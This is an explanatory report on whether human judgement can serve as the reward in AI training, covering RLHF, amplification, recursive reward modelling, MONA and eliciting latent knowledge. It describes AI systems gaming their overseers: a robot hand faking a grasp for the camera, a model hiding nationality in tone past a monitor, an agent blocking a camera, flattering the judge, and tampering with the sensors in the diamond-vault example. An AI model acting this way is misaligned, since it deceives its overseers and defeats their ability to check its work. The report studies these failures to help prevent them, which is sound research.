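# Whether human judgement can serve as the reward for training AI, and the circularity this involves

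## How human judgement becomes a training signal

Many AI systems learn partly from human approval. People rate or compare a system's outputs, and training then makes the kind of output they approved of more likely. This approach suits tasks such as explaining something well or replying tactfully, where most people can recognise a good result even though nobody can write down a rule for producing one.

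Suppose a language model, a program trained to produce text, summarises the research on whether a certain drug prevents strokes. A person who has not read the trials gives the summary six out of seven, and the model learns only from that rating. She may have chosen six because the summary is accurate, or because it is clear, sounds confident and cites many trials, as accurate summaries often do. Training will push the model towards whatever earned the rating, but the number does not record what that was. Researchers disagree about whether this kind of judgement can itself be the reward, perhaps after the judge has had help with the hard parts. Much of the disagreement depends on how a rating becomes a change in the model.

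### From ratings to rewards

A *policy* is the rule by which a system chooses what to do next, given what it has seen so far. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. A *reward* is a number that scores an action or an output, and reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by trial and error to increase the reward it receives. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward, but where no score exists, a person has to supply one. The *overseer*, or judge, is the person, along with any helpers, whose judgement of the output provides the *training signal*, meaning the labels, comparisons or rewards from which a model learns.

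Asking an overseer for every reward would take far too long, since reinforcement learning can need thousands of hours of practice. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues instead trained a second network, the *reward model*, to predict which behaviour the overseer would prefer, and used its predictions to train the policy. The overseers watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better clip, taking three to five seconds per pair. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated robot could do repeated backflips, a behaviour for which the researchers had no reward function.

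This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied it to short summaries of Reddit posts, a task similar to the drug summary. They started with a language model already trained to imitate human-written summaries. They sampled several summaries of the same post, asked hired labellers which of two was better, and published 64,832 of these comparisons.

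Then they fitted the reward model, r, which takes a post and a summary and returns a single number. One formula connects these numbers to the labellers' choices:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid converts any difference in score into a probability between 0 and 1. Two summaries with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning the comparison, while a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three points gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues note that chess ratings work in much the same way, with the difference between two players' Elo points giving an estimate of the chance that one beats the other. The scores are unknown at first, so training adjusts them to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The penalty on a comparison is 0.13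 if the reward model puts the chosen summary two points ahead, and 2.13 if it puts it two points behind.

The formula assumes that one number per output can account for what people choose. If someone prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, no set of scores fits those preferences. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert points out that human preferences can form such loops when the options are complex, and that they also drift during labelling and change with the framing of the question. The reward model still places outputs on a single scale despite these inconsistencies.

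In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that it writes summaries with high scores. Stiennon and colleagues did not maximise r alone. They used

R(y) = r(y) − β log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

where π(y) is the probability that the new policy gives to summary y, π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets the strength of the correction. The second term charges the policy for drifting away from its starting point, because far from there it would produce summaries unlike any the labellers had compared, and the scores would be guesswork. Fresh comparisons on the new policy's output help with the same trouble. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept up the same rally without end.

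Judged by human preference, the method worked very well. People preferred a small RLHF model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size trained only by imitation. But a summary can score highly without being good, for two reasons. First, the reward model's scores can differ from the overseer's judgement. Stiennon and colleagues had people improve summaries with small edits. When the edits made a summary shorter, the reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while a separate group of people preferred it 76.4% of the time. The reward model favoured length more than people did. More comparisons and larger reward models narrow this gap. Second, the overseer can approve of a summary that isn't good, and more comparisons don't help with that. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from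 Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) classes this problem among the limits that no improvement within RLHF can fully remove, because the reward model learns only from the overseer's approval.

### Where a signal can come from

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by the training signal available for them. Some tasks have an *algorithmic* signal and don't depend on human approval, since a program can determine who won a game of Go. Others have a *human* signal, as when people label photographs or judge whether a car drives well. The rest are *beyond human* scale, because no single person can perform them or take in enough of the material to judge how well a machine has performed them. The paper's examples are setting economic policy, advancing the frontier of a science and guarding a large computer network.

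The algorithmic kind has become much more common since then. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the change. In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT followed the steps described above. By 2024, openly published recipes had added a stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and in 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek made that stage central to its R1 model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how a checking function can replace the reward model in this method, giving a reward when an answer is correct and zero otherwise. Describing a model as learning only from ratings is therefore now a simplification, but it is still a fair picture of training on tasks without an answer key, such as deciding how much weight a summary should give to each of forty trials.

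The drug summary doesn't fit neatly into either the human or the beyond-human kind. A labeller can read a whole Reddit post before judging a summary of it, but the person with the drug summary would need weeks to read the trials. Even the easier checks are less reliable than they look. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checking a model's summaries of passages missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

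As an example of a task beyond human scale, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei consider choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. A model could learn to imitate human judgements of such designs, but those judgements may be far from the best available. It could learn from how transit systems turn out, but each data point takes about ten years. Or its trainers could settle for something they can measure now, such as users' reported satisfaction, but a model that maximises that measure may keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

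"Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" proposes *decomposition*, which means splitting a task into subtasks that are easier to do or to judge, then combining the results. To compare two transit designs, for example, a person could ask which serves more people, which costs less, and what could go wrong with each. The first question can be split again into questions about particular routes, groups of passengers and forecasts of demand, until each is small enough for a person to handle. In amplification, the training scheme built on this idea, the overseer hands subtasks to copies of the model being trained. The splitting can be inefficient, as long as it yields a somewhat better answer than the model gives unaided, because the model can then learn from the difference. But someone still has to weigh cost against comfort when combining the results, and the paper states that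 no external measure of a good answer guides that step, so the standard is implicit in how the person combines them.

### Three ways of going in a circle

Anyone who trains a system on human judgement and then uses human judgement to evaluate it can be accused of circular reasoning. That accusation conflates at least three different things. The distinctions and their names are original to this report.

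In a *circularity of standard*, the judgement is both the measure of success and the thing whose correctness is in question. Stiennon and colleagues defined their goal as summaries "as good as possible, according to our judgments", trained labellers to judge as they did, and measured success by how often people preferred the results. Labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). These figures are good evidence that the group applied a common standard, but they would not reveal a mistake that the whole group shared. How much this matters depends on the task. Lambert's *The Nature of Preferences* contrasts asking which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better with asking who is president of the United States. With the poems, there may be nothing beyond people's judgement to get wrong, but whether a drug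 prevents strokes does not depend on what anyone judges.

A *circularity of influence* arises when the system in training affects the judgements on which it is trained. Every output affects its own rating, which is fine if it does so by being better. The problem arises when the output changes the judge's standards instead. Suppose the drug summary opens with a confident account of why older trials are worthless. The reader believes it, and from then on marks down every summary that cites those trials. This can happen whether or not anything in the model aims at it.

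In a *circularity of assistance*, the judge relies on help from models trained on earlier judgements. Sometimes this is planned. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed that agents trained on a user's feedback should help the user evaluate the next agent. It also happens without being planned, as Casper and colleagues note that people paid for knowledge work increasingly pass it on to chatbots. If the reader of the drug summary asks last year's model to check the citations, and last year's readers never rewarded careful checking, their neglect affects this year's ratings even though the model's check looks like an independent opinion.

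One kind of circularity can occur without the others. If a panel judges a model's poems without help, and the model does not affect the panel's taste, the only circularity is that of standard.

### Noise and systematic error

Raters also tire, misread sentences and click the wrong button. This noise is a lesser problem than any of the three circularities because it tends to average out. Suppose each rater has a 70% chance of picking the better of two summaries, independently of the rest. A majority vote among 25 of them picks the better one about 98% of the time. But if one summary is wrong and sounds confident enough that each rater has a 70% chance of preferring it, the majority picks the wrong summary about 98% of the time, compared with 70% for a single rater.

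A *systematic error* is a mistake of judgement that follows a pattern a learner can predict. Casper and colleagues describe a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object while its overseers saw only a flat picture of the scene. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because from there it looked as if it was grasping the object. Hiring more overseers would not have helped, because they would have seen the same picture.

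Random mistakes are easy to allow for. Christiano and colleagues assumed that an overseer answers at random 10% of the time, which changes the predicted chance that the overseer picks clip a to 0.9 × sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)) + 0.05. This chance never rises above 95%, so one mistaken click cannot force the scores to extremes. The better clip is still more likely to be picked, but by a smaller margin. Experiments support this up to a point. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), human labellers made mistakes 5 to 10% of the time, which did little harm in most games but considerable harm in one, Montezuma's Revenge. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models trained with 25% random label noise scored 0.804 on a standard test, against 0.843 with clean labels.

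Experiments with automatic checkers allow a sharper comparison, because researchers can choose which errors the checker makes. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small language models on sums with decimals, using a deliberately flawed checker. Moderate random errors slowed learning but barely changed the final result. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model began opening its answers with that word. It still did mostly correct arithmetic, but stopped improving too early. When the accepted word was "python", the model began to write imitation program code followed by an invented result. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) gives its final accuracy as 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. Other systematic errors did less harm. A checker that wrongly rejected one format of correct answer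 only delayed learning, because the model learned to avoid that format. The damage came from errors that rewarded wrong answers the model could learn to produce.

Gupta and Joshi surveyed 58 studies of such checkers and concluded that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. In one of those studies, a model's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 4.8% to 72.0% even though the experimenters had reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. With clean rewards, it rose to 75.9%. Another model collapsed when they reversed 30%, so models tend to tolerate noise but don't always do so.

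Human raters are not programs, so applying these results to them is an inference, though a natural one, because a learner needs only a predictable mistake, whoever makes it. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) work out that rater effects cancel only if they are independent across people and over time and centre on a stable preference. If distressing work pushes many raters the same way for months, averaging does not remove the effect, even when no rater influences another. They offer this as a hypothesis to test and have not measured it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) contains a related derivation for flattery, which shows that if raters on average favour answers that agree with the user over answers that correct the user, the learned reward does too. Some regular biases cancel. A rater who marks everything two points too high does not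 affect a comparison, because the formula uses only the difference between two scores. A bias towards confident summaries remains, because it raises one score and not the other.

The three circularities matter because they affect errors that persist through training. If the judgement used as the reward is also the standard for checking it, nobody has a way to detect the error. A system that influences its judge can create new errors or make old ones worse, and assistance from earlier models can carry an error from one round of training into the next.

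### Four views and four questions

Researchers give four broad answers to whether a human judgement, such as the reader's six, can be the reward. Some hold that judgement suffices, provided that tasks too large for one person to judge can be broken into smaller ones. Critics reply that a system trained this way learns about the judge instead of the truth, and may become an evaluation simulator, a model that says what the judge would believe. Others hold that judgement is evidence about what people want, and that a system should reason from it instead of maximising it. A fourth group holds that part of the signal must come from an outside reference, meaning information that does not derive from the judge's impression of the output, such as a test result, a measured outcome or an authorised specification. These views differ on whether hard tasks break into parts that people can judge, whether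 training exploits the judge's mistakes, whether the judge stays independent of the system, and whether people can be wrong about their own values.

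## The case that judgement suffices when tasks are decomposed

Paul Christiano, lead author of the 2017 paper on learning from preferences and the 2018 paper on amplification, has argued in detail that human judgement can be the reward. He argues that an overseer can judge well enough when given enough time, enough help and small enough steps to look at, and that the system in training can supply much of the help. He doesn't assume that people judge hard things well unaided.

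### Hugh and Arthur

Christiano began in 2014 with an essay, *Approval directed agents*, about a person called Hugh and an AI agent called Arthur. Before acting, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action, on a scale from 0 to 1, if he considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating:

chosen action = argmax over a of E[Hugh's considered rating of a]

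Here E is the average over everything Arthur is unsure about, and argmax picks the action with the largest average. Most writing about advanced AI instead assumes a goal-directed agent, which picks the action that best leads to some outcome. The two agents choose differently when Hugh can't see why an action is good. In chess, for example, Arthur makes the move Hugh would think best, even when a goal-directed player would win with a different one.

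Arthur therefore acts only on what looks good to both of them, and the essay concedes that his decisions can't exceed the lesser of their two abilities. But the Hugh in the formula is hypothetical, so his ability can be raised in several ways. One Hugh can oversee any number of agents, and can think about each decision for longer than anyone would pay for in practice. He can have computers, assistants and hindsight. He can also rate much smaller decisions, such as which line of play to examine next in a chess game rather than which move to make. If Arthur makes billions of those choices a second, all of them well considered, he can play far better than Hugh. Finally, Arthur can advise Hugh on how to be a better overseer, or oversee a more powerful successor himself.

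Hugh's ratings have to reflect how bad each mistake would be, as well as which action is best. Suppose Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to whatever turns out best and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so Arthur drives. If Hugh still gives 0 for driving onto a collapsing bridge but 0.995 for waiting needlessly, the expected rating for waiting rises to about 0.995, so Arthur waits.

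Predicting Hugh's ratings also involves decisions, such as which calculation to do next. If Arthur makes those by pursuing accurate prediction as a goal, the approval-directed agent contains a goal-directed one. Christiano answers that Hugh's approval can govern the internal steps too. He thinks this could be safer than maximising approval of the final action, because Hugh would not approve of a search for his own mistakes, whereas an agent that maximises approval of its final action will take actions he overrates by mistake.

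This risks an infinite regress, since checking whether Hugh approves of a step takes further steps. Christiano replies that approval stops applying at the level of ordinary code. A computer moves a number from one register to another because that is the next instruction, even when it is running a goal-directed program. Someone chose the instructions and rules of thumb because they lead to behaviour Hugh approves of, but following them doesn't require checking whether Hugh approves.

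That resolves the logical objection. The practical question is whether anyone can build an intelligent agent this way without goal-directed behaviour arising inside it. Christiano called this probably the most important question for later work. He worried particularly about a search that treats agents as black boxes and keeps those with the best measured behaviour, because it gives so little control over what happens inside them, but he thought people were unlikely to build AI that way. RLHF looks closer to that search than to Arthur, because it scores a network's outputs without specifying its internal steps.

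The essay also argues that approval-directed agents "fail gracefully". If Hugh is apathetic and rates everything superficially, Arthur will do sloppy work and Hugh will soon notice, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a motive to hide the error from anyone who might correct it. But this example involves inattention, which is closer to noise than to systematic error. If Hugh reliably overrates confident summaries, Arthur will write confident summaries, and nothing about them will prompt Hugh to reconsider his ratings.

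### Manipulating the judge

An agent that gets its reward from a judge can sometimes get more reward by manipulating the judge than by doing the task. Such tampering with the source of reward is called wireheading, and it has an easy and a hard version.

In the easy version, the designers have a function that scores outcomes correctly, and they put it in a box that hands out rewards. An agent that predicts and maximises the box's future output will alter the box if it can. The remedy is to have the agent score its plans with the current function. A plan that includes rewriting the function then gets no credit for the rewriting, because the unaltered version scores it.

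The hard version arises because no such function exists for most of what people want, and the nearest thing is a person. An agent that aims to satisfy a human can succeed by making the human easier to satisfy. Approval direction tries to turn this back into the easy problem by using the person in place of the function. Suppose Arthur could spend this week flattering Hugh until Hugh approves of anything. Hugh would now rate the flattery 0.1, but afterwards he would rate every week 0.95, whereas he would rate honest work 0.7 every week. Over ten weeks, flattery totals 8.65 and honest work totals 7, so an agent that maximises total future approval flatters. An approval-directed Arthur compares only the present Hugh's ratings of this week's options, 0.1 and 0.7, so he does the honest work.

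The protection depends on Hugh judging the action before it affects him, and it fails if the description of the action misleads him. It also creates two new difficulties, because someone has to trust Arthur's learned model of Hugh, and Arthur has to compete with agents that plan ahead freely.

### Judging a random few

Arthur needs some real ratings to learn from. Under *counterfactual oversight*, the system chooses an action before a random draw determines whether a person will review it. In every other case the system acts on its prediction of what the person would have said. If the draw selects one decision in 100,000, a system that makes a million decisions a day needs about ten reviews a day. The reviewer can spend hours on each and finish long after the system has acted.

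The most important detail is that cases are drawn for review after the system has decided them. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, another of Christiano's essays, points out that ordinary training data often differ from the cases a system meets later, so a pattern that held in training can fail in use. With a later draw that the system cannot predict, reviewed cases cannot differ noticeably from unreviewed ones, so a system that behaves well on the reviewed cases must also behave well on the rest.

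This guarantee covers only typical behaviour. If the same system makes a disastrous choice once in ten million decisions, it makes one every ten days, but a reviewer will see one only about once in 2,700 years. Random sampling also doesn't help when the reviewer is wrong.

*Concrete approval-directed agents* turns the idea into a procedure someone could program. One learner proposes an action, and 99% of the time the system carries it out. In the other 1% of cases, a second learner may challenge the proposal. A challenge brings in a human operator, who can start further approval-directed agents to look for faults. The operator then gives each learner +1 or −1, depending on whether the proposal was good and the challenge appropriate. The challenger gets zero for staying silent, so challenging has a higher expected reward only when the operator is more likely than not to agree.

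Christiano says that for this to work, AI systems would have to be nearly as good at explaining their choices as at making them. An operator with AI assistants would have to evaluate those explanations as well as she could if she were as intelligent as the assistants. The proposer would also have to be unable to learn to make proposals that survive every criticism but are not good. An earlier version included a weaker AI to filter what the operator saw. Christiano removed it after realising that the stronger learners might communicate with the filter, so making it weaker guaranteed nothing. He remarked that this "may serve as a bad omen of surprises to come".

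### Iterated amplification

Hugh's assistants become part of the training algorithm in the 2018 paper by Christiano and colleagues. Call the person H and the model X. The composite, Amplify(H, X), is the person working with several copies of the model. Training runs four processes side by side:

1. H takes a question, puts subquestions to copies of X one at a time, and writes an answer after seeing the replies. The system records every choice H makes.
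2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to predict which subquestions H asks and how H combines the replies.
3. H′ and copies of X answer many more questions in the same way, which spares H the work.
4. X learns to give the composite's answers directly, without the subquestions.

At first X answers at random, so the composite can answer only the questions that H can answer alone, and X learns to answer those. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into ones that X can now answer. X learns to answer the harder questions too, and the process repeats. If H asks five subquestions each time and every round of imitation is perfect, after five rounds X gives the answer that a team of 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 copies of H would reach. X doesn't have to reason as the team would, because it is trained on the answers without the tree of subquestions.

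If the rounds went on forever without error, X would satisfy X = Amplify(H, X). This X is Christiano's ideal limit, *HCH* (short for "humans consulting HCH"), a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. Christiano regards it as the best precise definition available of a person's enlightened judgement, though he grants that it has plenty of problems. One is that the more guarded Hugh is about the questions and answers he accepts, the more surely the result reflects his interests, but the less it can do. Christiano guessed that a system trained only to predict Hugh's answers would probably fall short of what the underlying technology can do, and that one trained to maximise Hugh's evaluation probably would not.

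### One question through two levels

In the earlier example of choosing between two designs for a city's transit system, one design might be a tram line and the other more buses. The person with the top question splits it into questions about usefulness, cost and risk, as before. Whoever receives the cost question splits it again into questions about construction, yearly maintenance, and how to weigh money spent now against money spent later.

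Suppose the replies are that the trams cost 900 million to build and 20 million a year to run, and the buses 300 million and 45 million. Over thirty years the trams cost 1.5 billion and the buses 1.65 billion, so the trams are cheaper. But if the person discounts future costs at 4% a year, the trams cost about 1.25 billion and the buses 1.08 billion, so the buses are cheaper. The right discount rate depends partly on interest rates and partly on how much the city cares about its later residents. Christiano and his co-authors hope that the model will learn such value judgements while it learns to estimate costs.

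After one round of training, X can answer the cost question in a single step. In the next round, the person at the top asks which plan costs less and gets a one-word answer. If the person below forgot to consider the disruption that construction causes, that answer won't show the omission.

### Tests without people

The 2018 experiments used five tasks whose answers a program could check. In one, the model saw a shuffled list that sends each of 64 items to another item, and had to say where an item ends up after applying the list up to 63 times. Applying it 13 times, for example, can be split into applying it six times, six more times, and then once. The other tasks included finding the shortest path through a network and adding up a function's values over a range of inputs.

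Amplification learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than training on the correct answers, and used about twice as much computation per question. It also needed far less expert input. Direct training took tens of millions of labelled examples, while amplification consulted the source of the decompositions between 6,000 and 24,000 times per task.

A hand-written program did the decomposing, with no human involvement. Christiano and colleagues state that the experiments therefore don't show whether people can decompose real tasks. (A later section covers the trials with people that followed.) The set-up also made the task easier by automatically supplying correct answers to questions at the bottom of the tree, such as "where does this item go after one application?" The experiments do show that a model can learn from a target made partly from its own answers without training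 breaking down, which wasn't obvious beforehand.

Errors could still have built up. If an answer needs two subanswers and each is right 99% of the time, the combined answer is right about 98% of the time. If the model then copies those answers and the next level builds on them, accuracy falls to about 73% after five levels, assuming nothing corrects the mistakes. In the experiments, accuracy fell only slightly from one level to the next. The program helped by returning a question mark whenever the subanswers contradicted each other, but an overseer can do this only for contradictions she notices.

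### Decomposing only the evaluation

In amplification, people break up the task itself, whereas in *recursive reward modelling*, proposed by Leike and colleagues, they break up only the judging. A user trains one agent on a narrow task with ordinary reward modelling. That agent then helps the user evaluate a second agent on a broader task, the second helps with a third, and so on. For example, a user training an agent to write fantasy novels can judge drafts from assistants' reports rather than reading every one in full. The assistants summarise the plot, trace how the characters develop and check the grammar. These jobs are simpler than writing a novel, so the user can train the assistants in the same way.

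The scheme assumes that evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Some mathematical problems have this property. Finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can take a very long time, but checking a proposed trip is quick. Leike and colleagues acknowledge an exception for questions with very few possible answers. Someone who can't tell whether a drug prevents strokes can't grade a bare "yes" either. They argue that evaluating becomes easier than producing again if the agent must also explain its answer, since checking an explanation is usually easier than finding one.

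Amplification in its 2018 form trains a model to imitate the composite, so training does not push the model beyond the composite's own answers. Recursive reward modelling trains an agent to find whatever the assisted user rates highest. That may be something the user could recognise as good but never have produced, or something the user wrongly rates highly. An incomplete breakdown of the evaluation is therefore more dangerous than in amplification. If nobody checks whether the novel's ending makes sense, for example, training does nothing to keep it sensible. Leike and his co-authors suggest having one agent propose the list of things to check and another criticise it for gaps, or judging the list by real-world results, which would add a standard independent of the judge. They leave open whether small errors in one agent grow into larger errors in the next.

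### Approving one step at a time

Better evaluation may still miss a plan spread over many steps, each harmless on its own. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a training method with much the same aim as the approval-directed agent. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for its own reward and for the rewards that follow:

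r(now) + γ r(next step) + γ² r(the step after) + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. MONA trains each action on

r(now) + approval(now)

and nothing else. The approval is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later on. The agent can still learn long plans, provided that each step looks worthwhile to the overseer in advance, but it gets no credit for a later payoff that the overseer didn't foresee.

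One experiment had a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, write tests for a programming problem and then a program, and rewarded it when the program passed those tests. The researchers prompted the model to program badly at first, to leave room for improvement. A second model rated the tests for correctness but not coverage. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and programs that did little more than pass them. It earned high reward but did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it earned less reward but did better on the good tests, although both methods used the same ratings.

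In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to signal nationality through tone. It described the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then used the tone to decide. The monitor that looked for mentions of nationality never flagged this. With MONA, the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the results barely changed, which shows that the penalty was not what kept nationality out of the text.

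The last experiment used a small grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. An agent trained over a long horizon blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes, while an agent trained one step at a time pushed in one.

These results support the argument that an agent has no reason to prepare a manipulation if it never gets credit for the outcome. They don't test whether human approval is good enough, because the approval came from a language model or from a value the researchers computed. In a 2025 podcast interview with David Lindner, one of the researchers, the host Filan pointed out that a trivial test is still a correct test, so a rater that judged only correctness would give it full marks under MONA too. Lindner thought this probably didn't happen mainly because the rater slightly preferred thorough tests, and argued that people would too. Filan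 also raised the researcher Richard Ngo's objection that an overseer who rates a first step by imagining where it leads can imagine wrongly. If she misjudges the book that an opening paragraph will lead to, her approval of the paragraph rewards a bad long-term plan, even though training optimizes only one step at a time.

MONA also fails if the approval depends on outcomes. When the researchers let a fixed copy of the model finish each loan decision and used the result as the approval, the coded nationality came back. This counts against hindsight, one of the aids Christiano offered Hugh. An overseer who sees results can correct her forecasts, but her approval then rewards anything that makes the results look good.

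Farquhar and colleagues prove that the method finds the best possible policy if the overseer's forecasts are perfect, and that forecasts based on an expert's way of working yield a policy at least as good as the expert's. But the method would probably never have found Move 37, a brilliant move in AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder. It also doesn't prevent deception within a single step, such as telling users what they want to hear. The researchers did not recommend it for the systems of 2025, because they thought people could still detect and correct those systems' misbehaviour.

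Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested approval from a trained model instead of an exact calculation. In the original grid data, a neural network trained with ordinary reinforcement learning blocked the camera in 91.5% of runs, while one trained with MONA never did and completed the task properly 99.9% of the time. With Heath's best learned overseer, the agent also never blocked the camera, but it completed the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes the low figure to too little training, at most 3,072 steps compared with about a million in the original. The absence of camera-blocking is therefore weak evidence of safety, because an agent that has hardly learned to push boxes has had little chance to learn to block the camera with them.

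### What the overseer still has to solve

Even a capable overseer has to turn her preferences into numbers that training can use. Christiano lists six problems with this that he considers relatively straightforward. The first is that some effects take decades to appear, too late for training to use, so the rating has to include the overseer's forecast of them. People are also inconsistent. If someone estimates how happy Alice will be in a year if she has a cup of coffee, and how happy she will be if she doesn't, the difference between the two estimates will be mostly noise. It works better to ask directly which of two actions is better, and to train two agents against each other, rewarding each by how far its proposal beats the other's.

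Another problem is uncertainty about the overseer's own values, which requires a common unit for weighing one possibility against another. A mixed basket of goods is a more stable unit than money. If there is a chance that the overseer will decide money is worthless, everything else becomes enormously valuable when measured in money in that case, and the case dominates the agent's decisions. Stakes also vary, from a cent to thousands of dollars, and rare, important decisions can get lost among common, trivial ones. Training can show the important ones more often and shrink their rewards to match. For some tasks, such as writing an email by trying random strings of letters, nearly every attempt is worthless, so the learner needs hints such as partial credit, which training should phase out later. A rating that reflects everything the overseer cares about may also take far longer to work out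 than the action itself. Christiano proposes rating only a small sample and having the system learn from unrated cases too.

He distinguishes three harder problems. The overseer has to reason better than an unaided person, which is the purpose of amplification. Her evaluation has to hold up against a capable agent that finds the evaluation's weak points. She also has to know what the agent knows, or a bad action can look like a good one. For example, a painting may seem original to a judge who doesn't know which paintings the agent copied from.

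Christiano calls this last problem *informed oversight*. Suppose an agent defends a computer network, and experience suggests that a certain settings change prevents attacks, but nobody can work out why. If the overseer approves only of what she understands, the agent can't make the change, and a rival system without that restriction will protect its network better. But if she approves because attacks seemed to stop after similar changes, the agent can earn the same approval with a change that only hides the attacks from her.

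## The case that a system learns the judge instead of the truth

An overseer who approves a settings change because attacks seemed to stop cannot tell whether the change stops attacks or hides them. Sceptics think this problem is general. Training fits a model to a record of judgements, which reflect what the judge believed. Where the model can predict how those beliefs differ from the truth, it fits the record better by predicting what the judge believes than by predicting what is true.

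Suppose the reader of the drug summaries labels 1,000 claims as supported or unsupported by the trials, and gets 970 right. The other 30 rest on trials that stopped early because the drug seemed to be working. She doesn't know that such trials tend to exaggerate a drug's benefit, so she wrongly marks all 30 claims as supported. A model that always gives the true answer would differ from her labels on those 30 claims, while an evaluation simulator, which gives the answer she would give, would match all 1,000.

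Training penalises those disagreements. If each model gives its own answer a probability of 99%, its penalty is −log 0.99, or 0.01, for every label it matches and −log 0.01, or 4.6, for every label it misses. The total penalty is about 148 for the truthful model and about 10 for the simulator. Lowering the truthful model's confidence to 97%, the best single level for these labels, only reduces its penalty to about 135. Training therefore favours the simulator, even if nothing in the model aims to please anyone.

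If the 30 mistakes had fallen at random, no fact about the trials would predict them, and the truthful model would fit her next 1,000 labels as well as any model could. A large network can still memorise random mistakes. Schonfeld and Wisnia (2026), in *Learning under noisy supervision is governed by a feedback—truth gap*, trained networks on data with 40% random label noise. The networks fitted the training labels better than they predicted held-out examples, and the gap disappeared when the labels were clean. Unlike random mistakes, the reader's 30 mistakes follow a rule about how she judges, so a model that has learned them will also rate the next early-stopped trial as convincing.

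She could look for her mistakes and throw out those 30 labels. The simulator would lose its advantage, but both models would then match all 970 remaining labels, so the labels still wouldn't favour the truthful one.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano himself came to see this tie as a central difficulty. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a model to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. Latent knowledge here means information that the model uses to make predictions but that people cannot observe.

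"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, people judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out a plan whose video looks good. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and its video would still look perfect. Yet the AI must represent the tampering somehow, or it couldn't have predicted what the camera would show afterwards.

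An obvious remedy is to add a second output, the *reporter*, which answers questions such as "is the diamond still in the room?" People train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, and hope that it will answer honestly in the hard ones. Christiano and his co-authors describe two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's information into human terms. If the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, for example, the translator finds the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the predicted video would conclude. Both give the right answer in every training case, but if a thief leaves a convincing fake, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is there.

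Christiano and colleagues then tried to build training data that would distinguish a reporter that tells the truth from one that simulates a human observer. One person could operate the vault and try to fool another, and the operator would supply the labels. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws. The operator exploits flaw 9, while the observer checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the label wrong, but one that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks all 100 flaws, gets it right. That second reporter will still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

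The next attempt, which bears directly on the case for decomposition, is to have AI assistants teach the operator whatever the predictor has learned. The assistants could come from amplification, recursive reward modelling or debate, in which two models argue before a human judge. Christiano and colleagues assume that these methods work as well as anyone hopes, and still find a gap. The predictor learned through gradient descent, the repeated small numerical adjustments that train a neural network, while people learn through explanations, experiments and arguments. Nothing guarantees that the two processes acquire the same knowledge with the same resources. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold may take far less computation to train than one that can also explain why. The assisted operator would then know less than the predictor, and a reporter that simulates the assisted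 operator would match every label.

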